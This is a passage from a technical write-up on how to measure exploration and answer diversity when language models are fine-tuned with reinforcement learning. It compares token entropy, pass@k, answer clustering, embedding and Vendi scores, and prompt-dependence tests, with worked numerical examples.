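Entropy ended at 0.015 when they trained only on tokens whose advantage was zero or positive, and at 0.88 when they trained only on tokens whose advantage was zero or negative, so the collapse comes from reinforcing successes. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks was nearly the same in the two runs, at 42.3% and 42.7%. Many remedies target the tokens responsible for the collapse. According to *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), existing methods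 work by amplifying updates that raise entropy or suppressing those that lower it.

### Why an entropy value is hard to interpret

Entropy tracks varied wording. Jin and colleagues raised and lowered entropy with positive and negative bonuses, and its average rank correlation with a score based on distinct-n was 0.88. Distinct-n can't distinguish varied ideas from varied phrasing, so the correlation is weak evidence that entropy can.

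The relation between entropy and performance depends on the task. Over the course of training on maths, the rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy was −0.89 on a coding benchmark, 0.05 on AIME 2025 and 0.63 on an instruction-following test. Yu and colleagues compared six training methods at two model sizes and found that the ranking by entropy did not match the ranking by accuracy. One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training. It still raised accuracy on MATH500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems, from 48.6% to 61.0% for the smaller model and from 36.0% to 71.0% for the larger one.

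One reason is that the average mixes successful and failed rollouts. In all 12 trained models that Yu and colleagues examined, failed rollouts had higher token entropy than successful ones. When they compared right and wrong answers to the same questions, the difference was statistically significant in 10 of the 12. Suppose successful rollouts have an entropy of 0.1 and failed ones 0.3. If the success rate rises from 25% to 75%, average entropy falls from 0.25 to 0.15, even though entropy hasn't changed within either group. Logging the two averages separately makes this visible and requires no extra measurements.

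Entropy also doesn't capture the shape of the distribution, and *Beyond Entropy* (2026) points out that different distributions can have the same entropy. An even choice between two tokens has about the same entropy as a distribution with 90% on one token and the other 10% spread evenly over 40 tokens, although only the even choice has more than one likely token. Deng and colleagues use a different statistic, the *rollout branching factor*, which counts the tokens needed to cover 95% of the probability. It is 2 for the even choice and 21 for the other distribution, so it distinguishes the two, but it is higher for the one with the long tail of unlikely tokens.

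Rising entropy isn't necessarily a good sign either. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) found that entropy rose sharply at the onset of reward collapse, which it defines as the reward falling below half its value within 50 steps and staying there for at least ten. Measuring entropy over whole answers instead of tokens doesn't solve the problem. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) notes that invalid answers vastly outnumber valid ones, so high whole-answer entropy may just mean that the model is producing many different invalid answers.

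### Pass@k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. The developer doesn't know $p$, and substituting the observed success rate for it gives an estimate that is too low on average.

The standard method is to sample $n$ answers, where $n$ is at least $k$, and count the $c$ correct ones. The developer then works out what share of all possible sets of $k$ answers would include a correct one. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ such sets, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of them contain only wrong answers, so

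$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Every set of $k$ is a fair sample of $k$ answers, so the average over all the sets is an unbiased estimate. With 16 answers of which 2 are correct, and $k = 4$, there are 1,820 sets. Of these, 1,001 contain only wrong answers, which gives a pass@4 of 0.45. Substituting the observed rate of 2/16 would have given 0.41. The score for a benchmark is the average over its problems.

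Two policies with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@$k$ at higher $k$. Suppose one policy always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Its pass@1 and pass@4 are both 0.5, because more attempts never help. Another policy solves every problem half the time. Its pass@1 is also 0.5, but its pass@4 is $1 - 0.5^4$, or about 0.94. The second policy also gives GRPO more training signal, since 87.5% of its groups of four contain both right and wrong answers, while none of the first policy's groups do.

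Pass@k is a better measure of useful exploration than entropy because gibberish doesn't raise it, but it doesn't measure how many approaches a policy uses. The second policy would have the same pass@4 if it used one method throughout and made a careless mistake half the time.

### Does training widen or narrow what a model can solve?

Many researchers treat pass@k at large $k$ as the limit of what a model can solve. In 2025, Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning usually improves pass@1 but can leave a model behind its untrained version at large $k$. They took this as evidence that the training doesn't extend reasoning ability beyond that of the base model. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, saw the same pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tested it on MATH500:

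| Attempts ($k$) | Untrained model | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.5% | 77.5% |
| 4 | 83.8% | 84.6% |
| 8 | 88.2% | 86.6% |
| 64 | 94.0% | 91.0% |
| 256 | 96.2% | 93.0% |

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives the usual interpretation of pass@$k$ curves. If pass@1 rises while performance at large $k$ stays level or falls, training has mainly shifted probability among solutions the base model could already produce. If the trained model solves problems that the base model could not solve in the same number of attempts, training has extended the model's reasoning capacity.

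Chen, Zheng and colleagues object that a falling total can hide new solutions. They note that training uses only a small number of rollouts per problem. If one rollout in eight is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8 and the estimated pass@256 is $1-(7/8)^{256}$, which is indistinguishable from 1. Further training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it can still narrow the policy. They call such updates *overtraining*. In their run, training for 20 passes through the data instead of 5 raised average pass@1 on two benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

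This argument is slightly too strong, because one success in eight may be luck. A problem with a true success rate of 1% is solved at least once in about 8% of groups of eight, and its pass@256 is 92%, which leaves some room to improve. But the experiments don't depend on this approximation. The team tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts and found that training made some of them solvable, while a larger number of other problems went from solved to unsolved. Some of the apparent gains could be chance, since a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing all 256.

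In a second, more convincing experiment, the team updated the policy only on problems with no correct rollout among eight, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. As in Nie and colleagues' method, every wrong answer counted as −1, so the policy moved away from its failed attempts. Updating only on problems with more successes could lower pass@256, and the decline grew with the number of successes.

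They then built a method that puts most of the weight on unsolved problems. Its pass@256 matched or beat the base model's on all four benchmarks. On AIME 2025, it scored 63.3% against the base model's 53.3%, a difference of only three problems out of 30. Its pass@1 was lower than GRPO's on all four benchmarks.

Deng and colleagues gave three related models 640 attempts at each of 60 competition problems. The first was a base model, the second had also been trained on worked solutions, and the third had been trained on worked solutions and then with reinforcement learning. In every pair of models, each solved at least one problem that the other did not. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) therefore recommends reporting which problems the base model solved but the trained model did not, along with the final score.

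The newest results, from Yu and colleagues in November 2026, are inconclusive, and each comes from a single run. For a model with 3 billion parameters, four of six training methods ended with a higher pass@64 on MATH500 than the untrained model, but by less than one point. For a model with 7 billion, none of the five methods with a reportable score beat the untrained model. GTPO, the method whose entropy collapsed early, had the lowest pass@64 at both sizes.

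On this evidence, ordinary reinforcement learning lets a model solve some new problems but often leaves it unable to solve a larger number that it could solve before. The balance depends on which problems the updates come from. The pass@k comparisons described here all use models with about 7 billion parameters or fewer, so they are a poor guide to how much the largest models gain.

### Lucky guesses and scoring rules

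With enough attempts, a model can reach the right answer without solving the problem. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a policy that guessed at random would have a pass@1 of 0.1%, a pass@256 of 23% and a pass@1,024 of 64%. Real models don't guess uniformly, but luck can still affect comparisons between trained and untrained models. An untrained model that scatters its answers widely is more likely to hit the right one by chance than a trained model that keeps repeating the same wrong answer. Some of the trained model's apparent loss of ability at large $k$ could therefore come from making fewer lucky guesses.

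Deng and colleagues acknowledge the objection and read a random sample of outputs. They found that valid reasoning supported most of the correct answers, particularly at larger $k$. This makes it unlikely that luck explains most of the scores, but they give no error rate, so luck could still explain a gap of a few points. A stricter version of pass@k counts a correct answer only if the reasoning is also valid, which requires a person or another model to read the reasoning.

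The scoring rule and sampling settings also affect measured scores. Chen, Zheng and colleagues accept an answer if any boxed expression in the rollout is correct, which raises the base model's scores on every benchmark. They conclude that part of the early gain from reinforcement learning comes from the model learning to present answers in the expected form. With this rule and a temperature of 0.6, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 64.5% on MATH500 before reinforcement learning. Jin and colleagues, who used a temperature of 1.0 and their own scoring, measured 43.8% for the same model. Pass@k curves are therefore comparable only when they use the same scoring rule and sampling settings.

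### Counting distinct final answers

For problems with a checkable answer, a developer can count how many different final answers the policy gives. A program treats mathematically equivalent answers as the same, so 1/2, 0.5 and 3 count as two. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) found fewer than 50 different answers per question on average, even with many samples. This makes answers practical to count, unlike the possible reasoning texts, which are far too numerous.

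They used it to track exploration during training instead of only comparing the finished model with the original. If training draws 16 rollouts per question in each pass through the data, ten passes produce 160, which they compared with 160 samples from the untrained model. They counted the questions solved so far and, in a similar comparison, the different answers given. They did this for a Llama model and a Qwen model, each on an easy and a medium set of maths questions.

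Reinforcement learning solved questions faster at first, but the untrained model eventually solved more with the same number of samples. The trained policy also gave fewer different answers, even on questions it had never solved. GRPO gets no reward signal from a group of rollouts that are all wrong, so training on the unsolved questions couldn't have caused this loss of diversity. Song and colleagues conclude that it spread from the solved questions. Becoming more certain on easy problems therefore also reduces exploration on hard ones, where exploration matters most.

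The count of distinct answers is most informative on unsolved questions. Once a policy reliably solves a question, it should give only one answer, so a fall in the overall count may just mean that the policy is solving more questions. Two different methods that reach the same result also count as one answer, while three arithmetic errors in the same method can count as three. The measure doesn't work for essays or stories, which have no final answer to compare.

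### Clusters of equivalent answers

For open-ended requests, the developer needs a way to decide which answers are equivalent. NoveltyBench, a 2025 benchmark, uses a trained classifier to determine whether two answers are functionally the same, then groups equivalent answers and counts the groups. The wallet recommendations described earlier would form one group before the training for variety and three or four after it, depending on how the classifier treated the repeated shop.

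*I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) points out that the classifier is only 79% accurate. Four answers make six pairs, so if errors were independent, the classifier would judge all six pairs correctly only 24% of the time. Averaging over many prompts reduces the effect of random errors, but it would not correct a consistent tendency to treat rewordings as new ideas.

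Yu and colleagues apply the same approach to mathematics. They use a model to group correct, validly reasoned solutions by core strategy, and they check the grouping against human judgements. They calculate the *effective number* of strategies as $e^H$, where $H$ is the entropy over strategies instead of tokens. Four equally common strategies give 4, while one strategy at 97% and three at 1% each give 1.18.

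All the trained models with available results had lost some variety, retaining between 84% and 99.9% of the original effective number. Models that retained more tended to have a higher pass@64, with a rank correlation of 0.81 across six methods for the smaller model and 1.00 across five for the larger. With so few methods, this is only suggestive, but it is what we would hope to see if the measure captured useful exploration.

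### Embedding distance and the Vendi score

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A simple measure of variety is the average distance between the embeddings of all pairs of answers. The distance for each pair is often calculated as 1 minus their *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction. If every pair of answers has a similarity of 0.9, the average distance is 0.1.

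Embeddings did well on the human-written sets of short texts that Tevet and Berant built to test diversity measures. The best single cut-off on an embedding score separated high-variety from low-variety sets with 89.7% accuracy on the part of that test where Khoriaty and colleagues report that their own method performed best. Diversity is harder to measure this way in reasoning rollouts. All solutions to one geometry problem share a topic and most of their symbols, so their embeddings may lie close together even when the methods differ.

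The *Vendi score*, which Dan Friedman and Adji Bousso Dieng introduced in 2022, turns similarities into an effective number of different answers. The developer puts the similarities of all $n$ answers into a table $K$, with 1s on the diagonal, and calculates the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $K/n$. These add up to 1, like probabilities, and the score is

$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big)$$

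If four answers form two pairs, with identical answers within each pair and completely dissimilar answers across pairs, the eigenvalues are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, and the score is 2. Three answers score 3 if they are completely dissimilar, 2.38 if every pair has a similarity of 0.5, and 1.34 if every pair has a similarity of 0.9. The score doesn't require a sharp line between "same" and "different", as clustering does. But it is only as good as the similarities used to compute it, and a set of unrelated nonsense answers would score highly.

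### Progressive conditional surprise

Khoriaty and colleagues avoid embeddings and use a language model's ability to notice patterns in its input. A fixed scoring model, separate from the policy, reads the answers one after another. If the answers repeat the same idea, the later ones should be easy to predict from the earlier ones. The surprise of the $k$-th answer $r_k$ to prompt $p$, in bits per byte of text, is

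$$a_k = -\frac{1}{\lVert r_k\rVert}\log_2 \theta(r_k \mid r_1,\dots,r_{k-1},p)$$

where $\theta$ is the probability from the scoring model and $\lVert r_k\rVert$ is the answer's length in bytes. The researchers average over random orderings of the answers and take the last value, $a_n$. Random text is always surprising, so they multiply $a_n$ by a coherence term, $C = 2^{-\bar h}$, where $\bar h$ is the average surprise of each answer when the scoring model reads it alone.

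Suppose each answer has a surprise of 1 bit per byte when read alone, so that $C$ is 0.5. If the last answer's surprise is still 0.8 after the model has read the others, the score is 0.40. If it drops to 0.05 because the answers are near copies, the score is 0.025. Random characters at 6 bits per byte would have a $C$ of 1/64 and a score of 0.09.

In a test on artificial sets of answers with Qwen2.5-3B as the scoring model, pure noise scored 0.05, repetitions of one idea 0.09 and coherent answers of three kinds 0.19. But scrambled versions of varied answers scored 0.29, the most of any set, so the coherence term suppresses pure noise but not partly garbled text. On Tevet and Berant's sets, the method reached at best 84.6% accuracy, lower than the embedding score.

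The measure was better at tracking a real model through training. OLMo-2-7B's score fell from the base model's level after training to imitate example answers, fell again after preference training, and fell again after reinforcement learning. The test used general and creative prompts, with ten answers of at most 100 tokens each, so the result may not carry over to long reasoning. Khoriaty and colleagues also note that a set of answers can be diverse by this measure even if they all fail at the task.

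| Measure | What it detects | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | Growing certainty about the next token | Whether the spread is over ideas, wording or errors | Almost none |
| Pass@k | Whether repeated attempts solve more problems | Number of methods; lucky guesses | Up to hundreds of samples per problem, and an answer key |
| Distinct final answers | Narrowing on unsolved problems | Different methods with the same answer | An equivalence check on existing rollouts |
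| Clusters of equivalent answers | Number of different answers or strategies | Distinctions the classifier gets wrong | A trained classifier or judge; 120 comparisons for 16 answers if it checks every pair |
| Embedding distance | Average difference in meaning | Different methods on the same topic | One embedding per answer |
| Vendi score | Effective number of different answers | Whatever the similarity measure misses; whether answers make sense | Embeddings plus a small matrix calculation |
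| Progressive conditional surprise | Patterns shared across a whole set | Whether answers are correct; partly garbled text | A scoring model, run once per ordering (50 orderings in the human-label test) |

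## Telling useful variety from degenerate output

A variety score can rise because the policy has begun to write gibberish, fall because the policy has stopped making mistakes, or stay level while the policy's reasoning loses its connection to the question. To tell these cases from real changes in exploration, a developer also has to check whether the rollouts are usable attempts and whether they depend on the prompt.

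### Variety within a prompt and dependence on the prompt

In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) trained language models as agents that reason, act and receive a new observation over several turns. They found that entropy could stay high even when a model reused the same template across different inputs, and they named this failure template collapse. The conference summary compares it to a student who memorizes one fill-in-the-blank essay and uses it for every question.

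Their diagnosis starts from a standard identity:

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

Here $X$ is the prompt and $Z$ is the reasoning text, or *trace*. $H(Z)$ is the entropy of the traces pooled across all prompts, and $H(Z \mid X)$ is the average entropy of the traces for a single prompt. The remaining term, $I(X;Z)$, is the *mutual information* between prompt and reasoning, also called the reasoning's *input dependence*. It measures how much you can learn about the prompt from a trace. The entropy that developers usually log corresponds only to $H(Z \mid X)$.

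Suppose there are two equally likely prompts, A and B, and four possible traces, numbered 1 to 4. Where the table lists two traces for a prompt, the policy produces each half the time. The amounts are in bits, and one bit is the entropy of an even choice between two options.

| Regime | Traces for A | Traces for B | Entropy within a prompt | Input dependence | Pooled entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
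| Diverse reasoning | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Template collapse | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Compressed reasoning | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Low-entropy collapse | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Entropy within a prompt is 1 bit for both diverse reasoning and template collapse, so it can't distinguish a healthy policy from one that ignores the prompt. Pooled entropy alone isn't enough either, because it is 1 bit for both template collapse and compressed reasoning, in which the policy produces a single, correct trace for each prompt.

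Collapse can also be partial, and entropy may then rise even as the reasoning comes to depend less on the prompt. Suppose the policy with diverse reasoning starts to use a fifth, stock trace in 30% of its rollouts on each prompt. Entropy within a prompt rises from 1 bit to 1.58, because the policy now has a third option, while input dependence falls from 1 bit to 0.7. Wang, Gui and colleagues prove more generally that if a share $\alpha$ of the reasoning comes from a source that does not depend on the prompt, at most $1-\alpha$ of the original input dependence remains.

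### Matching each trace to its prompt

Nobody can compute the mutual information of long texts exactly, so Wang, Gui and colleagues estimate it from the rollouts in a training batch:

1. Take $P$ prompts with $G$ traces each. Their main runs use 8 prompts and 16 traces, or 128 traces in all.
2. For every trace, compute the probability that the policy would give that exact text under each of the $P$ prompts.
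3. Count the trace as matched if its own prompt gives it the highest probability.
4. Divide the number of matches by the number of traces.

If the reasoning ignores the prompt, every prompt is equally likely to be the best match, and the share of correct matches is about $1/P$. That is 12.5% with 8 prompts and 1.56% with 64, so results from batches with different numbers of prompts are not comparable. A single batch is also noisy. With 8 prompts and 128 independent traces, the share would often fall anywhere from 7% to 18% by chance, and traces for the same prompt are not fully independent.

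The share of matches doesn't reflect how clearly each prompt wins. A second measure compares the trace's log-probability under its own prompt with the log of its average probability across all the prompts:

$$\log p(Z \mid X_i) - \log \frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P} p(Z \mid X_j)$$

In the example with two prompts, a trace has probability 1/2 under its own prompt. If the prompts have separate traces, its average probability across the two prompts is 1/4, and the difference in log probability is 1 bit. If they share traces, the average is also 1/2 and the difference is 0. The estimate is therefore exact in both cases.

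This score cannot exceed $\log_2 P$, which is 3 bits for a batch of 8. Wang, Gui and colleagues usually divide it by the length of the trace, so a policy that writes longer reasoning can score lower without becoming less responsive to the prompt.

The test requires no second model or new rollouts, but it does require more scoring. Scoring 128 traces under each of 8 prompts means 1,024 combinations, while ordinary training uses only the 128 that pair each trace with its own prompt.

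This measure's main weakness is that a trace can be matched to its prompt even if the reasoning isn't relevant. For example, a policy could copy the numbers from a question and add a generic plan, and the trace would still be easy to match. In later turns of a task, the prompt also includes the policy's own earlier reasoning, which may make the trace easy to match. Using only the first turn avoids that problem.

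### How well input dependence tracks success

The experiments cover seven tasks: the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, navigation across a frozen lake, two kinds of maths problem, web search, online shopping and programming. Most experiments use Qwen2.5-3B, and others use Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters or Llama-3.2-3B. In training without the team's remedy, input dependence fell before the success rate did, while entropy within prompts stayed high. Checking the output's format didn't help detect low input dependence, because some runs with this problem had almost perfectly formatted answers.

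Across runs with different training settings, the best of the input-dependence measures had a rank correlation of +0.39 with success, while the correlations for entropy were between −0.11 and −0.14. Input dependence therefore predicted success better than entropy did, but its correlation is modest, accounting for about 15% of the variation in the runs' success ranks. If both quantities were normally distributed, picking the run with the higher input dependence would identify the more successful of two runs about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The 0.39 is also the highest figure from a family of related measures, so it somewhat overstates how well such measures predict success.

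In individual Sokoban runs, task success and input dependence can differ widely. In one set of comparisons, the run with the highest success rate, 45%, had only 36% of its traces matched to the right prompt, while another run had 91% matched and succeeded 16% of the time. In a separate comparison, training on only the best and worst rollouts for each prompt raised success from 12.9% to 16.8%, while the input-dependence score fell from 0.83 to 0.20. A sharp fall in input dependence is a good reason to read some rollouts, but it doesn't establish that the policy is getting worse at the task.

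### Why reasoning might stop depending on the prompt

Wang, Gui and colleagues attribute template collapse to prompts whose rollouts all receive about the same reward. These prompts provide little or no reward signal, but the drift penalty and the entropy bonus still act on every rollout. The team proves that the reward-driven update for a prompt is at most proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards. In a group of 16 rollouts, the standard deviation is 0.52 with eight successes and 0.25 with one, so the maximum update is about half as large with one success. The proof doesn't carry over directly to GRPO, which divides the advantages by the standard deviation.

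To test the explanation, the team sorted Sokoban prompts by how much their rewards varied and trained a separate model on each quarter:

| Prompts used in training | Success rate | Input-dependence score | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most varied rewards | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Least varied rewards | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

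Input dependence fell with each reduction in reward variance, but entropy did not always fall. The policy trained on the least varied rewards had higher entropy than the one trained on the second quarter, but succeeded little more than half as often. This is better evidence than the correlation across runs because the researchers set the variance themselves.

It supports only half of the explanation, though. The policy learns more from prompts with varied rewards, whether or not the drift penalty and entropy bonus do any harm. The drift penalty also pulls the policy towards its starting model, whose reasoning presumably did depend on the prompt. In the team's training curves, runs that used entropy or KL regularization as a remedy kept their input dependence, while the unfiltered baseline lost it. Low reward variance probably contributes to template collapse, but the role of the drift penalty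 and entropy bonus is less certain.

The proposed remedy updates the policy only on the prompts with the most varied rewards, which extends *DAPO*'s rule of discarding groups with identical scores. With PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, this raised Sokoban success from 12.9% to 28.9% and the average over four tasks from 67.6% to 74.5%, but with GRPO, success on the frozen lake task fell by 3 points.

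*Translation with Thought* (2026) reports a similar collapse in machine translation. After training with reinforcement learning alone, reasoning traces from 15 subject areas had an average embedding similarity of 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the paper's own method. Comparing traces across prompts is easy, but it doesn't distinguish template collapse from low-entropy collapse. To tell them apart, a developer also needs to measure how similar the traces for the same prompt are.

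### Nonsense can raise or lower a diversity score

A policy can respond to its prompt and vary its answers but still write unusable text. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) gives clear examples, although most of its experiments involve no training. In the standard set-up, three copies of a model converse for 200 or 1,000 rounds without a set topic. The team counts the different words used so far and computes an embedding for each block of ten rounds. *Within-run diversity* is the distance between a block and the first block of the same conversation. *Cross-run diversity* is the average distance between separate conversations at the same stage.

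Vocabulary size alone can make a model seem to be exploring far more even when its diversity has fallen. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 made the vocabulary of Microsoft's Phi-4 about 36 times as large, but reduced its within-run diversity from 0.15 to 0.02 and its cross-run diversity from 0.45 to 0.02. In GPT-4-mini, vocabulary grew 21-fold, while within-run diversity fell from 0.11 to 0.03 and cross-run diversity from 0.27 to 0.04.

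Within a conversation, diversity was generally highest at intermediate temperatures, so randomness doesn't always reduce variety of meaning. At a temperature of 2, the transcripts were full of sentence fragments, stray code and words from unrelated languages. Their diversity scores were low, plausibly because an embedding model produces similar embeddings for different long stretches of random fragments.

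The same study also produced nonsense that raised a diversity score. Kong and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to move away from what it and the other copies had already written. At each turn, the policy sampled six candidate messages, and each received the reward

$$r = 0.7\ln(1 - s_{\text{recent}} + \varepsilon) + 0.3\ln(1 - s_{\text{early}} + \varepsilon)$$

where $s_{\text{recent}}$ is the candidate's similarity to recent messages, $s_{\text{early}}$ is its similarity to the first three rounds, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents a logarithm of zero. A candidate with a similarity of 0.9 to both scores about −2.30, and one with a similarity of 0.1 scores about −0.11. The reward has no term for coherence, so an original idea and a string of random symbols score the same if they are equally dissimilar to the earlier text. Only a penalty for drifting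 from the original model discourages the symbols.

Cross-run diversity rose by 0.26 compared with the untrained model because each run degenerated into different repetitive nonsense. One run filled its messages with variants of "next step" in English and Chinese, and another kept repeating fragments of the word "mathematical". The increase was the only significant gain in cross-run diversity from any of the 13 kinds of intervention in the study.

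Within-run diversity was similarly misleading. It was 0.40 higher than in the untrained model when measured from the first ten rounds, but the gain fell to 0.09 and was no longer statistically significant when measured from the second ten. The policy had moved once, early on, and then mostly stayed where it was. Changing the starting point of a comparison is an easy way to tell continuing exploration from a single jump.

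High temperature and diversity training both produced degenerate text but had opposite effects on cross-run diversity, so embedding distance can't be used to check whether text is valid. Kong and colleagues validated their distances by asking two strong models to judge 200 pairs of passages, and the judgements agreed well with the distances. However, all the passages came from standard conversations, so the validation doesn't cover degenerate text.

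### Standard counts can stay level while the text changes

Repetition and random wording push word counts in opposite directions, so the two kinds of damage can cancel out. *Richness Is Not Evenness* (Srivastava, 2026) demonstrates this with *self-training*, in which a model learns to imitate its own output. The main experiment trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on its own text for nine generations. Self-training uses no reward, so the study shows how the measures behave, not what reinforcement learning does to a policy.

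Besides the usual counts, Srivastava measured *Rényi entropies*, a family that gives more or less weight to common words:

$$H_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log_2 \sum_i p_i^{\alpha}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the text taken up by word $i$. At $\alpha = 0$, the formula gives the logarithm of the number of different words, regardless of how often each occurs. At $\alpha = 2$, it depends on the chance that two randomly chosen words are the same, so common words count the most. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the formula becomes ordinary entropy, and as $\alpha$ grows without limit, only the most common word matters.

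Suppose one word makes up half of a text and eight others make up 6.25% each. After training, only four words remain, at 25% each. $H_0$ falls from 3.17 bits to 2 because there are fewer words, while $H_2$ rises from 1.83 bits to 2 because no single word dominates. Whether the text has become more or less diverse therefore depends on which entropy the developer reports.

The next table shows how GPT-2 changed over nine generations when it generated its training text at three temperatures. The last row uses *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, in this case a novel held out from training. A ratio above 1 means the model got worse.

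| Change after nine generations | Temperature 0.9 | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-2 | −0.485 | +0.024 | +0.335 |
| Self-BLEU | +0.197 | −0.019 | −0.060 |
| Number of different words | −87% | −43% | +85% |
| $H_2$, in bits | −0.89 | +0.94 | +4.87 |
| Perplexity, relative to the start | 7.8 | 3.8 | 8.1 |

At a temperature of 1.0, distinct-2 and self-BLEU barely changed, and the direction of the change varied across the five repetitions of the experiment. Yet the model had lost 43% of its vocabulary, the word "the" had fallen from 4.9% to 1.8% of the text, and perplexity had risen to 3.8 times its original value. At 0.9 and 1.1, the model was about equally damaged, but distinct-2 fell sharply at one temperature and rose sharply at the other.

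Falling $H_0$ combined with rising higher-order entropy is not a reliable warning sign. Srivastava found that training on human-written text produced the same combination while perplexity improved to 0.60 times its starting value. Across the settings tested, no single entropy's direction of change reliably identified a worse model. Srivastava therefore recommends reporting several entropies for texts of equal length, together with an independent measure of quality. The study measured perplexity on a single novel, which is a narrow measure of quality, and included no human ratings.

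### Variety can fall because errors disappear

A diversity score can also fall because the policy has improved. Suppose a policy gives four answers to a problem. Two are correct and use the same method, and two are wrong in different ways. If a pair scores 0 when the answers match and 1 when they differ, five of the six pairs score 1 and the average is 0.83. After training, all four answers are correct and use that same method, so the average is 0. The average among correct answers was 0 both before and after training, so the policy has stopped making the errors without losing a successful method.

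Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, separate the diversity lost by removing errors from the diversity lost as correct answers become more alike. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt from the 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, an open family of models, and calculated the average embedding distance between all the answers and between only the correct ones. For example, if the first distance falls by 0.20 and the second by 0.08, 40% of the loss is narrowing among correct answers, and they attribute the rest to the removal of errors.

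The share of the loss of variety that came from narrowing among correct answers differed widely by task. It was 83.4% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as formatting rules, and between 57% and 64% on maths benchmarks. On the programming benchmarks, it was 38% for MBPP and less than 10% for HumanEval. The HumanEval figure depends on how similarity is measured, since a comparison of program structure still found that one trained model's correct solutions were fairly uniform.

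When a model's correct answers become less varied, it can gain less from sampling several answers. On one set of algebra problems, two models were correct about 49% of the time on the first attempt, but one had twice as much variety among its correct answers. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised that model's accuracy by 15% and the other's by 7%. Variety among wrong answers is less useful. When Karouzos and colleagues prevented a reasoning model from thinking before it answered maths problems, its answers contradicted one another more often and its accuracy fell. They describe the result as diverse wrong answers rather than diverse correct strategies.

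They also tracked diversity through each stage of training. In the reasoning version of Olmo 3, imitating answers written by two other models removed 62% of the base model's diversity. Training on pairs of better and worse answers removed another 4%, and reinforcement learning then restored 4%. The version that answers without reasoning started as a copy of the reasoning version after its imitation stage. Imitating answers from more varied sources then reduced the loss from 62% to 38%, and the next two steps removed another 23% and 5%. Models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93% of its diversity on average. A developer who compares the final policy only with the base model could therefore blame reinforcement learning for losses that happened earlier.

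The team removed the reasoning model's traces before measuring, so these figures describe only final answers and don't show whether reinforcement learning narrowed the reasoning itself. Counting distinct word sequences alone would also have given the wrong impression of the overall loss of variety. In story writing, the reasoning model's length-adjusted distinct-n score rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

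### An order for the checks

The sensible order is to check validity first, then measure variety among the valid rollouts, then test whether they depend on the prompt, and finally read some of them. Validity comes first because nonsense can pass the tests for variety and prompt dependence. If a policy wrote a different kind of gibberish for each prompt, its rollouts would be varied and easy to match to their prompts.

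For code and maths, a developer can define a valid rollout as one with a correct result. This gives the cleanest comparison, but it leaves nothing to count on problems the policy hasn't solved. It also excludes wrong answers that combine a promising method with an arithmetic slip. It is therefore better to keep one count of correct rollouts and another of rollouts that are at least coherent, complete attempts at the task in the expected language. The second definition also works for essays and stories, though someone has to decide what counts as an attempt. Logging the share of rollouts that fail this looser test is also useful. If raw variety rises while that share grows from 5% to 30%, the extra variety may come entirely from the failed rollouts.

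A comparison of variety among valid rollouts before and after training should include only prompts that had valid rollouts both times. Otherwise, newly solved problems, which are probably harder, enter only the later average. The comparison should also use the same number of valid rollouts per prompt, because more rollouts tend to contain more distinct answers. If a prompt had 4 valid rollouts before training and 12 afterwards, the developer can draw 4 of the 12 at random many times and average the results. This adjustment is necessary when counting answers or strategies. The average distance between pairs of rollouts doesn't systematically grow with the number of rollouts, although it is noisier when there are few.

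The next step is to run the matching test on a fixed set of prompts, after removing any restatement of the question from the traces. The result should be compared with the model's result at the start of training, since even a healthy policy will produce some traces that can't be matched to their prompts. The prompts should also call for different reasoning. Ten quadratic equations can all be solved with the same formula, so a policy that learns the formula may show less input dependence on them because it has improved. On a mixture of algebra, geometry and probability problems, improvement is a much less likely explanation for reasoning that fits every prompt equally well.

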